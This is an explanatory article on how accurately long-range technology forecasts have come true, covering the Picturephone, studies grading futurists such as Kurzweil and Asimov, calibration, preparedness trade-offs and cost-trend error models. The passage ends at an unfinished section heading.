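# How well can transformative technologies be forecast, and what if we prepare for the wrong thing?

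## What is being forecast, and what can go wrong when people prepare?

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines and techniques people will develop, when, and how widely they will use them. Governments use it to plan research and defence, and companies use it to decide what to build. It became an organised discipline only after the Second World War. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) dates its modern form to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Private companies took up forecasting in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s.

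The stakes are highest with transformative technologies, which change society as much as electricity, industry or agriculture did. Preparing for one can take many years, so people have to begin while they are still guessing what it will be.

### Four questions inside one forecast

The National Research Council's definition of a technology forecast takes in a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance and spread. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so it helps to pull them apart, and to add something the definition leaves out, which is what the technology does to the people who live with it. That gives four questions:

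1. Possibility: can anyone build it at all?
2. Timing: when does it reach a stated level of ability, cost or use?
3. Form: how does it work, who builds and controls it, how do people use it, and which dangers does it bring?
4. Effects: what does it do to society?

Video calling is a good test case because one company forecast it in detail and then spent heavily based on that forecast. There was never much doubt that video calling was possible. On 9 April 1930, Bell Telephone Laboratories showed reporters a working two-way video telephone linking two buildings in New York (*The Picturephone System*, 1971).

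Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of its own journal, forecast the timing, form and effects of the company's Picturephone. Julius Molnar, the executive vice president, predicted there that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication "before the turn of the century". He expected fewer trips for shopping and business, less need for dense cities, and perhaps an end to the growth of city traffic. The device was to be a desk set with a screen about five inches across, running on two extra pairs of telephone wires through the telephone company's own exchanges.

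Company officials predicted 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones a year after the launch there. According to NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II*, Chicago did better, peaking at 453 in early 1973, but few people wanted one at $160 a month, and AT&T, the parent company, halted the project that year. Development had cost $500 million, according to NYU's *The PicturePhone*. In *Anatomy of a failure*, the communications scholar Noll judged the Picturephone a market failure but an impressive technical success.

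Video calling did eventually become common. Pew Research Center's *The Internet and the Pandemic* reports that in April 2021, 81% of American adults said they had used video calls since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Molnar was right that the technology was possible and that people would like seeing a distant face, but he was wrong about the date by some two decades. He was also wrong about the form. The idea survives in apps such as Skype and FaceTime, as CBS News observed in *1964 World's Fair tech predictions had some hits, misses*, but these run over the internet on general-purpose devices, not on a telephone company's video set. His predictions about the effects were even less accurate. Cities still have traffic jams, and 68% of Pew's respondents said that everyday interactions that had moved online or to the telephone were useful but no replacement for meeting in person.

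The sceptics did no better. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, written when internet video was a niche product, claimed that most people "simply don't want to see or be seen" by the person they are talking to. The magazine had wrongly rejected the whole idea of video calling because one device had failed at one price.

Effects generally seem to be the hardest of the four to forecast. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technical changes themselves. The historian Jill Lepore came to a similar view after reading a 1968 volume of expert forecasts for 2018. Lepore wrote that most of the expected machines existed by then, but that most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated", in a passage quoted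 in *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018). In a radio interview carried by the public station WSHU (2018), Lepore called the reading distressing because the forecasters had all thought the machines would be wonderful. Unlike Wise, Lepore was judging a single book and gave no count of accurate and inaccurate predictions.

### How to measure a forecaster

The simplest measure of accuracy is the *hit rate*, the share of forecasts that prove correct. Published hit rates for technology forecasts tend to be modest. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that judges rated fewer than half of the forecasts on one famous list of 100 innovations as good and timely.

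A hit rate is meaningful only if the forecasts are worded precisely enough to check. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of forecasts that are and aren't. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored without first deciding what counts as reliable. Difficulty matters too, since a forecaster can get a high hit rate by predicting only the obvious.

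A *base rate* is how often something happened in comparable past cases. If 30 out of 100 new consumer devices reached a million users within ten years, the base rate is 30%. A forecaster would start with that estimate for another new device, then adjust for anything special about it.

The *reference class* is the set of cases the forecaster chose as comparable, and that choice can determine the forecast. Suppose the forecaster counts only devices that are useless unless the other person also owns one, and 1 in 10 of those reached a million users. The starting estimate for a video telephone then drops from 30% to 10%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about video telephones. Rare events may have no good reference class. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) give the example of analysts asking whether Russia will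 use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The Cuban Missile Crisis is a precedent, but the circumstances of 1962 were different. Transformative technologies present the same problem, since a class made up of electricity, industry and agriculture has only three cases.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. A hit rate doesn't measure this. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time should be judged very differently after claiming 90% confidence than after claiming 50%. Feedback appears to help calibration. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of predictions made early in that outbreak, singles out weather forecasters as particularly well calibrated and links overconfidence to the kind of feedback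 people get. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while someone forecasting a technology thirty years ahead may never find out. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without any insight, for example by giving 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin.

A *superforecaster* is a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that won a tournament which a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Mellers and colleagues describe superforecasters as the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each tournament year. To score accuracy, the organisers took the gap between the stated probability and the result for each possible outcome, squared it, and added up the squares, so lower scores were better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then happened scored 0.2² + 0.2²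 = 0.08, while one who gave 50% scored 0.5.

Superforecasters have demonstrated skill over short spans. One tournament question, reproduced in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. According to Muehlhauser, most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists extending these methods to distant questions as an open problem.

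### Why a date needs a range

Forecasters often answer the timing question with a single year, which is nearly always wrong and leaves out most of what a planner needs. For example, a forecaster might give a technology a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 25% within 10, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40, leaving a 25% chance that it arrives later or never. If asked for one number, this forecaster would say "twenty years".

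Suppose that a government needs ten years to prepare. Officials who hear only "twenty years" will start in year ten, expecting to finish just in time. They won't know that the forecaster's full range implies a 25% chance that the technology arrives before they start and a 50% chance that it arrives before they finish. Starting at once would cut the chance of finishing too late to 25%. But the officials also won't know that, if they start at once, there is a 25% chance that the finished preparations will go unused for thirty years or longer.

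People can also score ranges. *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States* did this for the week in which a flu season peaks. A 95% range should contain the true peak 95% of the time, and the study's 90% and 95% ranges were well calibrated. Flu returns every winter, so the researchers had many seasons to check against. A new technology arrives only once, so a single range for it cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, but the forecaster's ranges for many technologies can.

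The National Research Council notes that uncertainty generally grows with the time a forecast covers, so the forecast's range should widen too. Some forecasters describe several possible paths instead of giving dates. The summary of the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible that progress in artificial intelligence up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. These paths show the wide range of possible outcomes, but without probabilities a planner cannot tell how many resources to commit to each.

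### What happens when people act on a forecast

Accuracy is only part of a forecast's value. The National Research Council counts a forecast as successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. When the forecast is about a danger, the main decision is whether to prepare, and how well that decision turns out depends on what happens next.

| Outcome | People had prepared | People had not prepared |
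|---|---|---|
| The danger comes as expected | No error. The funders bear the cost of preparing. | Neglected warning. The people exposed to the danger bear the harm. |
| It comes in another form | Preparation for the wrong form. The funders lose much of their outlay, and the exposed still suffer. | Double miss: wrong forecast and no plan. The exposed bear the harm. |
| It comes much earlier | Unfinished preparation. The funders have paid, and the exposed bear whatever harm gets through. | Late start. The exposed bear the harm, and the public pays for emergency measures. |
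| It comes much later | Premature preparation. The funders pay for upkeep, or pay twice when stocks and plans go stale. | No error yet. The exposed pay later if people mistake the delay for safety. |
| It never comes | False alarm. The funders lose their outlay, and some people may suffer from the measures themselves. | No error. Nobody pays. |

The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 is the standard example of a false alarm. Britain's pandemic plan is the standard example of preparing for the wrong form of a threat, because it was designed for influenza and the 2020 pandemic was caused by a coronavirus. The people who fund preparation are often not the people exposed to the threat, which partly explains why the two groups disagree about how much preparation is enough.

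It can be hard to tell afterwards which cell a case belongs in. A case is a false alarm only if the danger would not have come even without the preparation. But when preparation prevents a disaster, the public also sees an expense and no disaster, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

Preparing for a danger can be the right decision even if the danger never comes. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of occurring and would do $1,000 million of damage, and that $50 million of preparation would prevent all of it. The expected saving is 10% of $1,000 million, or $100 million. That is twice the cost, so preparing is worthwhile even though there is a 90% chance of a false alarm. But if the danger is likely to take a form in which the same measures would prevent only 40% of the damage, the expected saving falls to $40 million, and the money is better spent elsewhere.

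### Two worries

People who fear false alarms argue that money, attention and political will are scarce, and that preparing for a danger that exists only in forecasts takes them away from dangers that are hurting people now. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, they say, and those who do seldom face consequences for being wrong. They also argue that rules and agencies created for an imagined technology remain after the forecast proves wrong, and burden whoever builds the real one.

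The opposite worry is that people will wait too long for certainty. Those who hold this view argue that conclusive proof of a new danger usually comes only once it has done damage. Laws, safety research and trained staff take years to put in place, so a society that waits until everyone agrees is choosing to face the danger without them. In their view, people can recover from a wasted budget but not from some disasters.

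Bengio and colleagues describe both risks for artificial intelligence as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable. In warning against acting too early, Bengio and colleagues accept that the danger may be real but question the remedy, while many sceptics go further and doubt the danger itself.

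Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a present harm against a possible later one, but much of it is about facts: how much warning people get before a danger does serious harm, how easily they can undo a mistaken measure, and how often forecasts of this kind come true. Researchers have studied the last of these by counting how many past forecasts came true.

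## How often do long-range technology forecasts come true?

In most counts, between a third and a half of long-range technology forecasts came true. Few such counts exist, and their rules differ so much that averaging the results makes little sense.

Four studies give an overall figure for accuracy. Albright had judges grade 100 innovations forecast in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts from 16 documents, most of them by governments and international bodies. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) compared 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 with what had arrived. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) published results that the consultancy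 Arb Research had compiled on the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | An average mark of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 435, on technology, population, the economy and resources | 10 or more | The event happened near enough to the forecast date | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
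| Kott and Perconti | Military technologies | 20–30 | No pass mark: experts rated how accurate the forecasts were | Average rating 0.76 |
| Karnofsky | 458 predictions by three writers | 30 or more | Clearly right in the scorers' view, ignoring near misses | Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%, Heinlein 32% |

Karnofsky also quotes a 37% accuracy rate from earlier research but doesn't name the study in the text. The figure matches the result in Mullins, where 47 of 128 technology forecasts were correct.

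### What counted as a hit

Albright used a strict rule to decide whether a forecast had come true (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). Each judge marked each forecast from 1 to 5 (1 "Bingo", 2 "Okay", 3 "Not Yet", 4 "Oops", 5 "What?"), and a forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower. If six judges chose "Okay" and two chose "Not Yet", the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed, even though three quarters of the panel thought it had come true. The forecasts with the best marks included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to the home, while those with the worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

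Kahn and Wiener's forecasts look worse when judged by calibration than by hit rate. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations by 2000. One of his reasons is that they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations and gave some of them odds as high as five to one, or 83%. If he is right, they were overconfident, since only about 45 of the 100 arrived by then. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

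Mullins, an engineer at a consultancy, counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's span on either side of the stated date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003, while one made in 1970 for 2000 passed if it came between 1991 and 2009. This wider window for longer forecasts may help to explain why accuracy did not fall with distance. The hit rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), from an earlier project by the same team, covered 300 technology forecasts and did find that shorter ones were more accurate. The two results can both be true, since Mullins looked only at forecasts of ten years or more.

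Mullins estimated that random guessing would score 21%, assuming that the guesser picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead and that the event happens at some point within a 59-year period. Muehlhauser, whose employer commissioned the study, does not find this baseline convincing. Mullins's figures also do not support her conclusion that every forecasting method beats guessing. Forecasts from expert opinion scored 17%. She counted them as better than guessing because the shortfall was not statistically significant, but that only means that they might not be worse.

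In her sample, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends were correct, against 16% of expert forecasts. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single document, a Delphi survey that RAND published in 1964, so the comparison may reflect one bad document more than a bad method. Fye and colleagues had found a more even split, with experts best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods best at predicting when. In the later sample, the experts did worse on both. Only about a third of the events they forecast had happened at all, against about two thirds for quantitative trends. This is partly because people use the two methods to forecast different things, and a population will usually reach a stated size eventually, while a new kind of machine may never appear.

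Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's finding covers only the 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis whose events eventually happened. This leaves out some of the most over-optimistic forecasts, because an event that still hasn't happened has no date to compare. *Futurism’s Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading of old predictions rather than a count, describes futurists as often too optimistic about dates but much better at judging what will be technically feasible.

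Kott and Perconti reported by far the highest figure, but their 0.76 is an average rating, not a hit rate. A set of forecasts that were each three-quarters right would score 0.75, even though a strict grader might count none of them as correct. The subject may also have raised the score, because armed forces take decades to develop and replace equipment. A well-informed writer in the 1990s could probably see that some of the weapons of 2020 were already being designed.

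Arb Research had the loosest material, since most of the predictions it found didn't say when they would come true. It generally gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Its staff searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. Some of the predictions hold up very well. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. But he was wrong that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and Clarke was wrong to expect robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

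### One futurist, graded at 86% and at 7%

A forecaster's score depends heavily on who grades the predictions, as the case of the inventor Ray Kurzweil shows. He began studying rates of technological change after concluding that technology businesses often fail because their timing is wrong, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* listed many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and people have argued ever since about how many came true.

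| Who graded | Predictions | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early count | 108, for 2009 | Entirely or "essentially" correct | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147, for 2009 | Entirely or "essentially" correct | 86% |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true | About half of those decided |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105, for 2019 | True or weakly true | About a quarter of those decided |
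| A strict reader, 2022 | 59, for various years | True as written and on time | 7% |

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 115 of his 147 predictions (78%) as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning they were off by only a year or two. Including those 12 brings the figure to 86%. In the earlier count, which IEEE Spectrum reported, he found 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct.

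In 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong published *Assessing Kurzweil*, for which volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong counted 172 predictions, while Kurzweil had counted first 108 and then 147. The count depends on judgement, and a grader who splits one successful passage into five predictions gets five correct predictions instead of one. The volunteers were told to ignore difficulty, and *Assessing Kurzweil* gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. The volunteers rated about as many predictions true or weakly true as false or weakly false, but only Armstrong rated all 172, and most of the others rated fewer than half.

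The 2020 exercise was more solid, with 34 volunteers, 24 of whom judged all 105 predictions for 2019. According to Karnofsky, 52% of the verdicts were "false", and verdicts of false or weakly false outnumbered those of true or weakly true by almost three to one.

Even here, the result depends on how the marks are combined. About 12% of all the individual marks were "true", but when the marks for each prediction are averaged, only 3 of the 105 predictions (3%) come out closest to "true". Averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle, so the lower figure doesn't show that 12% was inflated. If two thirds of the volunteers call a prediction true (1) and one third call it false (5), it averages 2.3 and ends up as "weakly true". Averaging also cuts the share of predictions closest to "false" to 30%.

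The 7% comes from a different list, Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, cited it as support when he repeated the 86% figure in an article. Of the 59 predictions that a strict reader could grade, 4 came true as written and on time. Including a few borderline cases raises this to 7 out of 62, or 11%. One prediction was that robotic leg supports would let paraplegic people walk by the early 2000s. A lenient grader could accept a prototype, but a strict grader would ask whether paraplegic people were using the devices, and few were.

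The gap between 86% and 7% has several causes: Kurzweil graded his own predictions, he gave credit for near misses, and the two lists of predictions differed. Vague wording widens the gap, because charitable graders will pass a vague prediction and uncharitable ones won't, as one reader noted in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*. The same reader argued that misunderstandings tend to lower the score, because a grader who misreads a prediction is in effect grading a random one, and most random predictions are false. The volunteers' results are probably the best guide, since neither Kurzweil nor a declared critic set the marks alone. They suggest that about half of his ten-year predictions were right, and a much smaller share of his twenty-year ones.

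### Is this record "fine"?

Karnofsky thinks the record of past futurists is decent. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding how seriously to take long-range forecasts, including those about transformative AI. To test the common view that predicting the distant future is hopeless, he chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than their accuracy. He found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor, and wrote that together one could call them "mediocre" but not "hopeless". He rates Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine.

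Professional futurists score poorly under the strict rule that gave Kurzweil 7%. Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) scores about 10%, and the physicist Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997) scores about 3% over roughly its first half. Others, such as Alvin Toffler (*Future Shock*), were mostly too vague to grade. These results suggest a harsher view than Karnofsky's, that long-range predictions by well-known futurists are close to worthless.

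Karnofsky's percentages leave out predictions that Arb marked as ambiguous or as near misses. If those count as failures, Asimov's success rate drops from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%, all still far above 3%.

Some of what Arb accepted as predictions is also questionable. One passage it rated "unambiguously right" only asked whether computers would make professional sport less interesting to watch. Another said the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which was already happening. Arb also initially gave Heinlein credit for predicting in 1949 that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. After a reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed to change the rating to ambiguous. To its credit, Arb offered to pay for corrections like this one.

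Using other graders would not necessarily fix the problem. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used AI language models to extract Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article and score them with a system like Arb's. Of the 10 predictions that matched Arb's, the models gave 7 the same score as Arb did. Spicer found the models generally harsher than Arb.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom to study. Dixon, Kaku and Kurzweil wrote books full of bold predictions, while Arb's three writers mixed bold predictions with many modest ones. Neither group is a fair sample of people who think about the future. Karnofsky avoided people famous for being right, but the "Big Three" of science fiction may still have been selected partly for accuracy, because a novelist whose imagined future soon looked silly might have lost readers.

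The two sides also disagree about what the record implies for today's forecasts. Karnofsky argues that the three writers were mostly guessing, with little preparation. Recent forecasters of transformative AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports, practised calibration and given probabilities, so he expects them to do better. His critics reply that these methods help only if the numbers that go into them are based on knowledge. They point to a model Karnofsky relied on, which puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 anywhere from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. If that price forecast is a guess, the rest of the model can't make the answer reliable.

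This evidence doesn't justify treating effort as worthless, but nobody has yet shown how much effort improves a forecast thirty years ahead. Tournaments with questions about AI have tested only shorter-range forecasts.

### A hit rate needs a measure of difficulty

By 2022 the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets. He mostly waits for someone to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. That takes good judgement, but it doesn't show that he forecasts more than twice as well as Asimov. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

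A forecaster's hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the events seemed at the time. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions and gets 50 right. If informed people thought each event was 90% likely, they would have expected about 90 hits, so 50 is a poor result. If they thought each event was only 10% likely, they would have expected about 10 hits, so 50 is an extraordinarily good result.

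Arb tried to measure difficulty by having its scorers rate each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something "prescient" with no trend to go on. Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein only 1 of 17. Subtracting these from the totals gives similar success rates on the easier predictions (42% for Asimov, 45% for Clarke and 42% for Heinlein), so Asimov's advantage over Heinlein comes entirely from the hard ones.

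Strangely, though, Asimov and Clarke did better on hard predictions than on easy ones. Hindsight may be the reason, since the scorers knew what had happened by 2022 and it is easier to call a prediction prescient if it came true.

A better measure would compare old forecasts with a simple baseline from the same time. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of educated people taken that year or a straight continuation of the existing trend, but such baselines rarely exist. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his studies of political forecasting by giving people a fixed set of answers. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, a random guesser will be right a third of the time, and that rate is the baseline a forecaster has to beat.

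Muehlhauser studied past long-range forecasts and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them, in large part because their wording was vague. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Mullins's researchers had similar trouble with another 1964 forecast, that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so the researchers suspected that the forecasters had meant something else.

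Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers could not find figures for exactly that year and had to estimate from other years. Mullins could check only 57% of the forecasts that were otherwise clear enough to use. If forecasts about things that governments routinely measure were also easier to get right, her hit rate overstates the accuracy of long-range forecasts in general.

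Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, so Muehlhauser could not measure their calibration. He also doubts that they had much reason to be accurate. Even for the most prominent exercises he found, nobody connected with the original study seems to have checked the results later. Someone who expects no check may prefer an interesting forecast to an accurate one. The historical hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurate careful forecasters could be if they knew they would be scored, though it may be a fair guide to the accuracy of the forecasts that officials usually get.

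Tetlock's work avoids most of these problems, but few of its results cover ten years or more. Muehlhauser checked the data from Tetlock's early work and found that expert accuracy had fallen towards chance, and by less than he had assumed. People often cite those early results as showing that accuracy falls all the way to chance after five years.

### Which fields do better

Despite these problems, several studies agree that people forecast computing and communication better than most other technologies. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list of forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields, which included materials, defence, aerospace and biotechnology. Kott and Perconti found that military forecasts were significantly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information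 than for those with physical effects, such as guns and missiles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were more accurate for computers and for autonomous or robotic machines, but could not explain why from their data.

A likely explanation is that computing followed unusually steady trends for decades, which also fits the success of trend analysis in Mullins. But a steady trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Kurzweil wrote mostly about computing and relied heavily on its trends, but his predictions for 2019 did badly. Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. Forecasts outside computing can also do well. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which used quantitative trends, got 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) right by Mullins's count.

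A forecast's field is a reasonable starting point for estimating how likely it is to come true, but only a starting point. A planner might assign a somewhat higher initial probability to a forecast about the price of computer memory than to one about a new kind of aircraft, then lower it if the forecast also depends on how people will choose to use the technology.

### Is a third to a half good enough?

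Karnofsky argues that forecasts of transformative AI deserve serious attention even if they are only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's. Whether he is right depends on how much time and money that attention takes.

Suppose a danger would do $1 billion of damage, and a $5 million study would help officials prevent a tenth of it, or $100 million. The study is worth its cost if the danger has more than a 5% chance of occurring. A $200 million programme that would prevent all of the damage is worth its cost only if the chance is above 20%. A planner who trusts the 37% figure should pay for either one, while a planner who trusts the 7% figure should pay only for the study. The dispute over how to grade futurists therefore matters much more for expensive preparations than for research and monitoring.

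A forecast with a one-in-three chance of being right could justify monitoring a technology, training some specialists or working out what a larger programme would need. But it would be a weak basis for committing a whole budget to a plan that depends on the technology arriving on one date.

Historical hit rates may overstate how often forecasts of transformative technologies come true. Most of the graded forecasts were about things like satellites, lasers, populations and fuel use, and few of these would have changed society as much as electricity did. Forecasts of transformative technologies are bolder than most of the graded ones, so Heinlein's 1 in 17 on hard predictions might be a better comparison than Asimov's 10 in 21, but the samples are too small to tell.

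A correct forecast may also leave out what a planner most needs to know. Albright's judges gave "Pervasive business use of computers" one of their best marks, but it would have been just as correct if companies had shared a few giant machines instead of putting one on every desk. An official who believed the forecast could still have prepared for the wrong thing by planning only for giant shared machines.

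## Why do forecasts miss the date and the form of a technology?

Some error about dates is unavoidable because the pace of technical progress varies by chance from year to year. Even a forecaster with good data and no bias will usually miss the date. For technologies with a long price record, forecasters can estimate how large the error will be.

### How far off should a good forecast be?

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. This pattern generalizes Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage changes, such a fall is a straight line. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) model each year's log cost as the previous year's plus a steady trend and a random shock. A shock's effect is permanent in this model,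 so if a silicon shortage raises the price of solar panels one year, the next year's fall starts from the higher price.

A forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the yearly changes over the past m years, then extends it τ years ahead. In the simplest case, each year's shock is independent of the others and has a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ. The variance of the forecast error is then

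σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The variance is the average squared error, so its square root is the typical error. The first term, τ, is the number of shocks that will hit the cost before the forecast date, each of which adds σ² to the variance. The second term, τ²/m, comes from error in the trend, which the forecaster estimates from m noisy years. An average over m years has a variance of σ²/m, and any error in the slope is repeated for τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, the uncertain trend adds more to the variance than the future shocks do.

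Suppose a device costs $100 today and its log cost falls by 0.10 a year, so its cost falls by roughly 10% a year. Let σ, the size of the shocks, be 0.15, and let the record cover 20 years. The trend and σ are close to what Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels.

| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Typical error in cost | Typical range | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | A factor of about 1.5 | $42 to $88 | Nearly 4 years |
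| 20 | $14 | A factor of about 2.6 | $5 to $35 | Over 9 years |

For the five-year forecast, the typical error in log cost is 0.15 × √(5 + 25/20) = 0.375, which means the cost forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 (e^0.375). Log cost falls by 0.10 a year on trend, so this error equals 3.75 years of progress. For the 20-year forecast, the typical error is 0.15 × √40, or about 0.95, which equals about 9.5 years of progress. About a third of outcomes would fall outside these ranges, so a planner could make no mistakes and still see the device reach its target price a decade early or late.

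Technologies that improve quickly tend to have larger random shocks to their cost, but the date they reach a given cost can still be easier to forecast. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate that the natural log of cost falls by an average of 0.50 a year, with typical yearly shocks of 0.24. With 20 years of records, a 20-year forecast would typically miss the cost by a factor of more than four but the date by only about three years, because the cost falls by that factor in about three years. This may be another reason, besides its steady trends, why computing has been easier to forecast than most fields.

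### How well has the model worked?

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from past dates as if they didn't know what came next. They fitted the trend to the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost for each later year and compared it with the real cost. Their records covered 66 technologies, including DNA sequencing and Japanese beer, and they kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

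The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but typical errors were about 1.4 times as large as the simplest version predicted. The likely reason is that shocks come in streaks, with one slow year tending to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for streaks, the model fitted the errors well at nearly every distance. They chose the strength of the streaks to get that fit, so it isn't an independent test, but it is still impressive that a single number worked for 20 different distances. In the example above, streaks of that strength would raise the typical error in the date to about 5 years for the five-year forecast and about 13 years for the 20-year one.

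In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, actual progress also tended to be a little slower than the trend implied, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen, so someone using the method in practice would probably have done worse.

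Expert forecasts can be even less accurate. According to research that Farmer and Lafond cite, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends alongside expert opinion.

Experts are most useful where a trend is about to bend or has barely begun. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) summarises Oxford forecasts in which the cost of solar power falls exponentially to between $3 and $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while the cost of wind power levels off towards a floor of about $35. Anyone who extended both trends as straight lines would get wind wrong. For new technologies, the choice of model can matter as much as the data. In *The structure of technological learning* (2026), Atouife and Jenkins studied machines that make hydrogen by splitting water.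 They found that cost paths differed widely depending on assumptions such as whether manufacturers of different designs and in different regions learn from each other's experience or only from their own.

### Late arrivals and early ones

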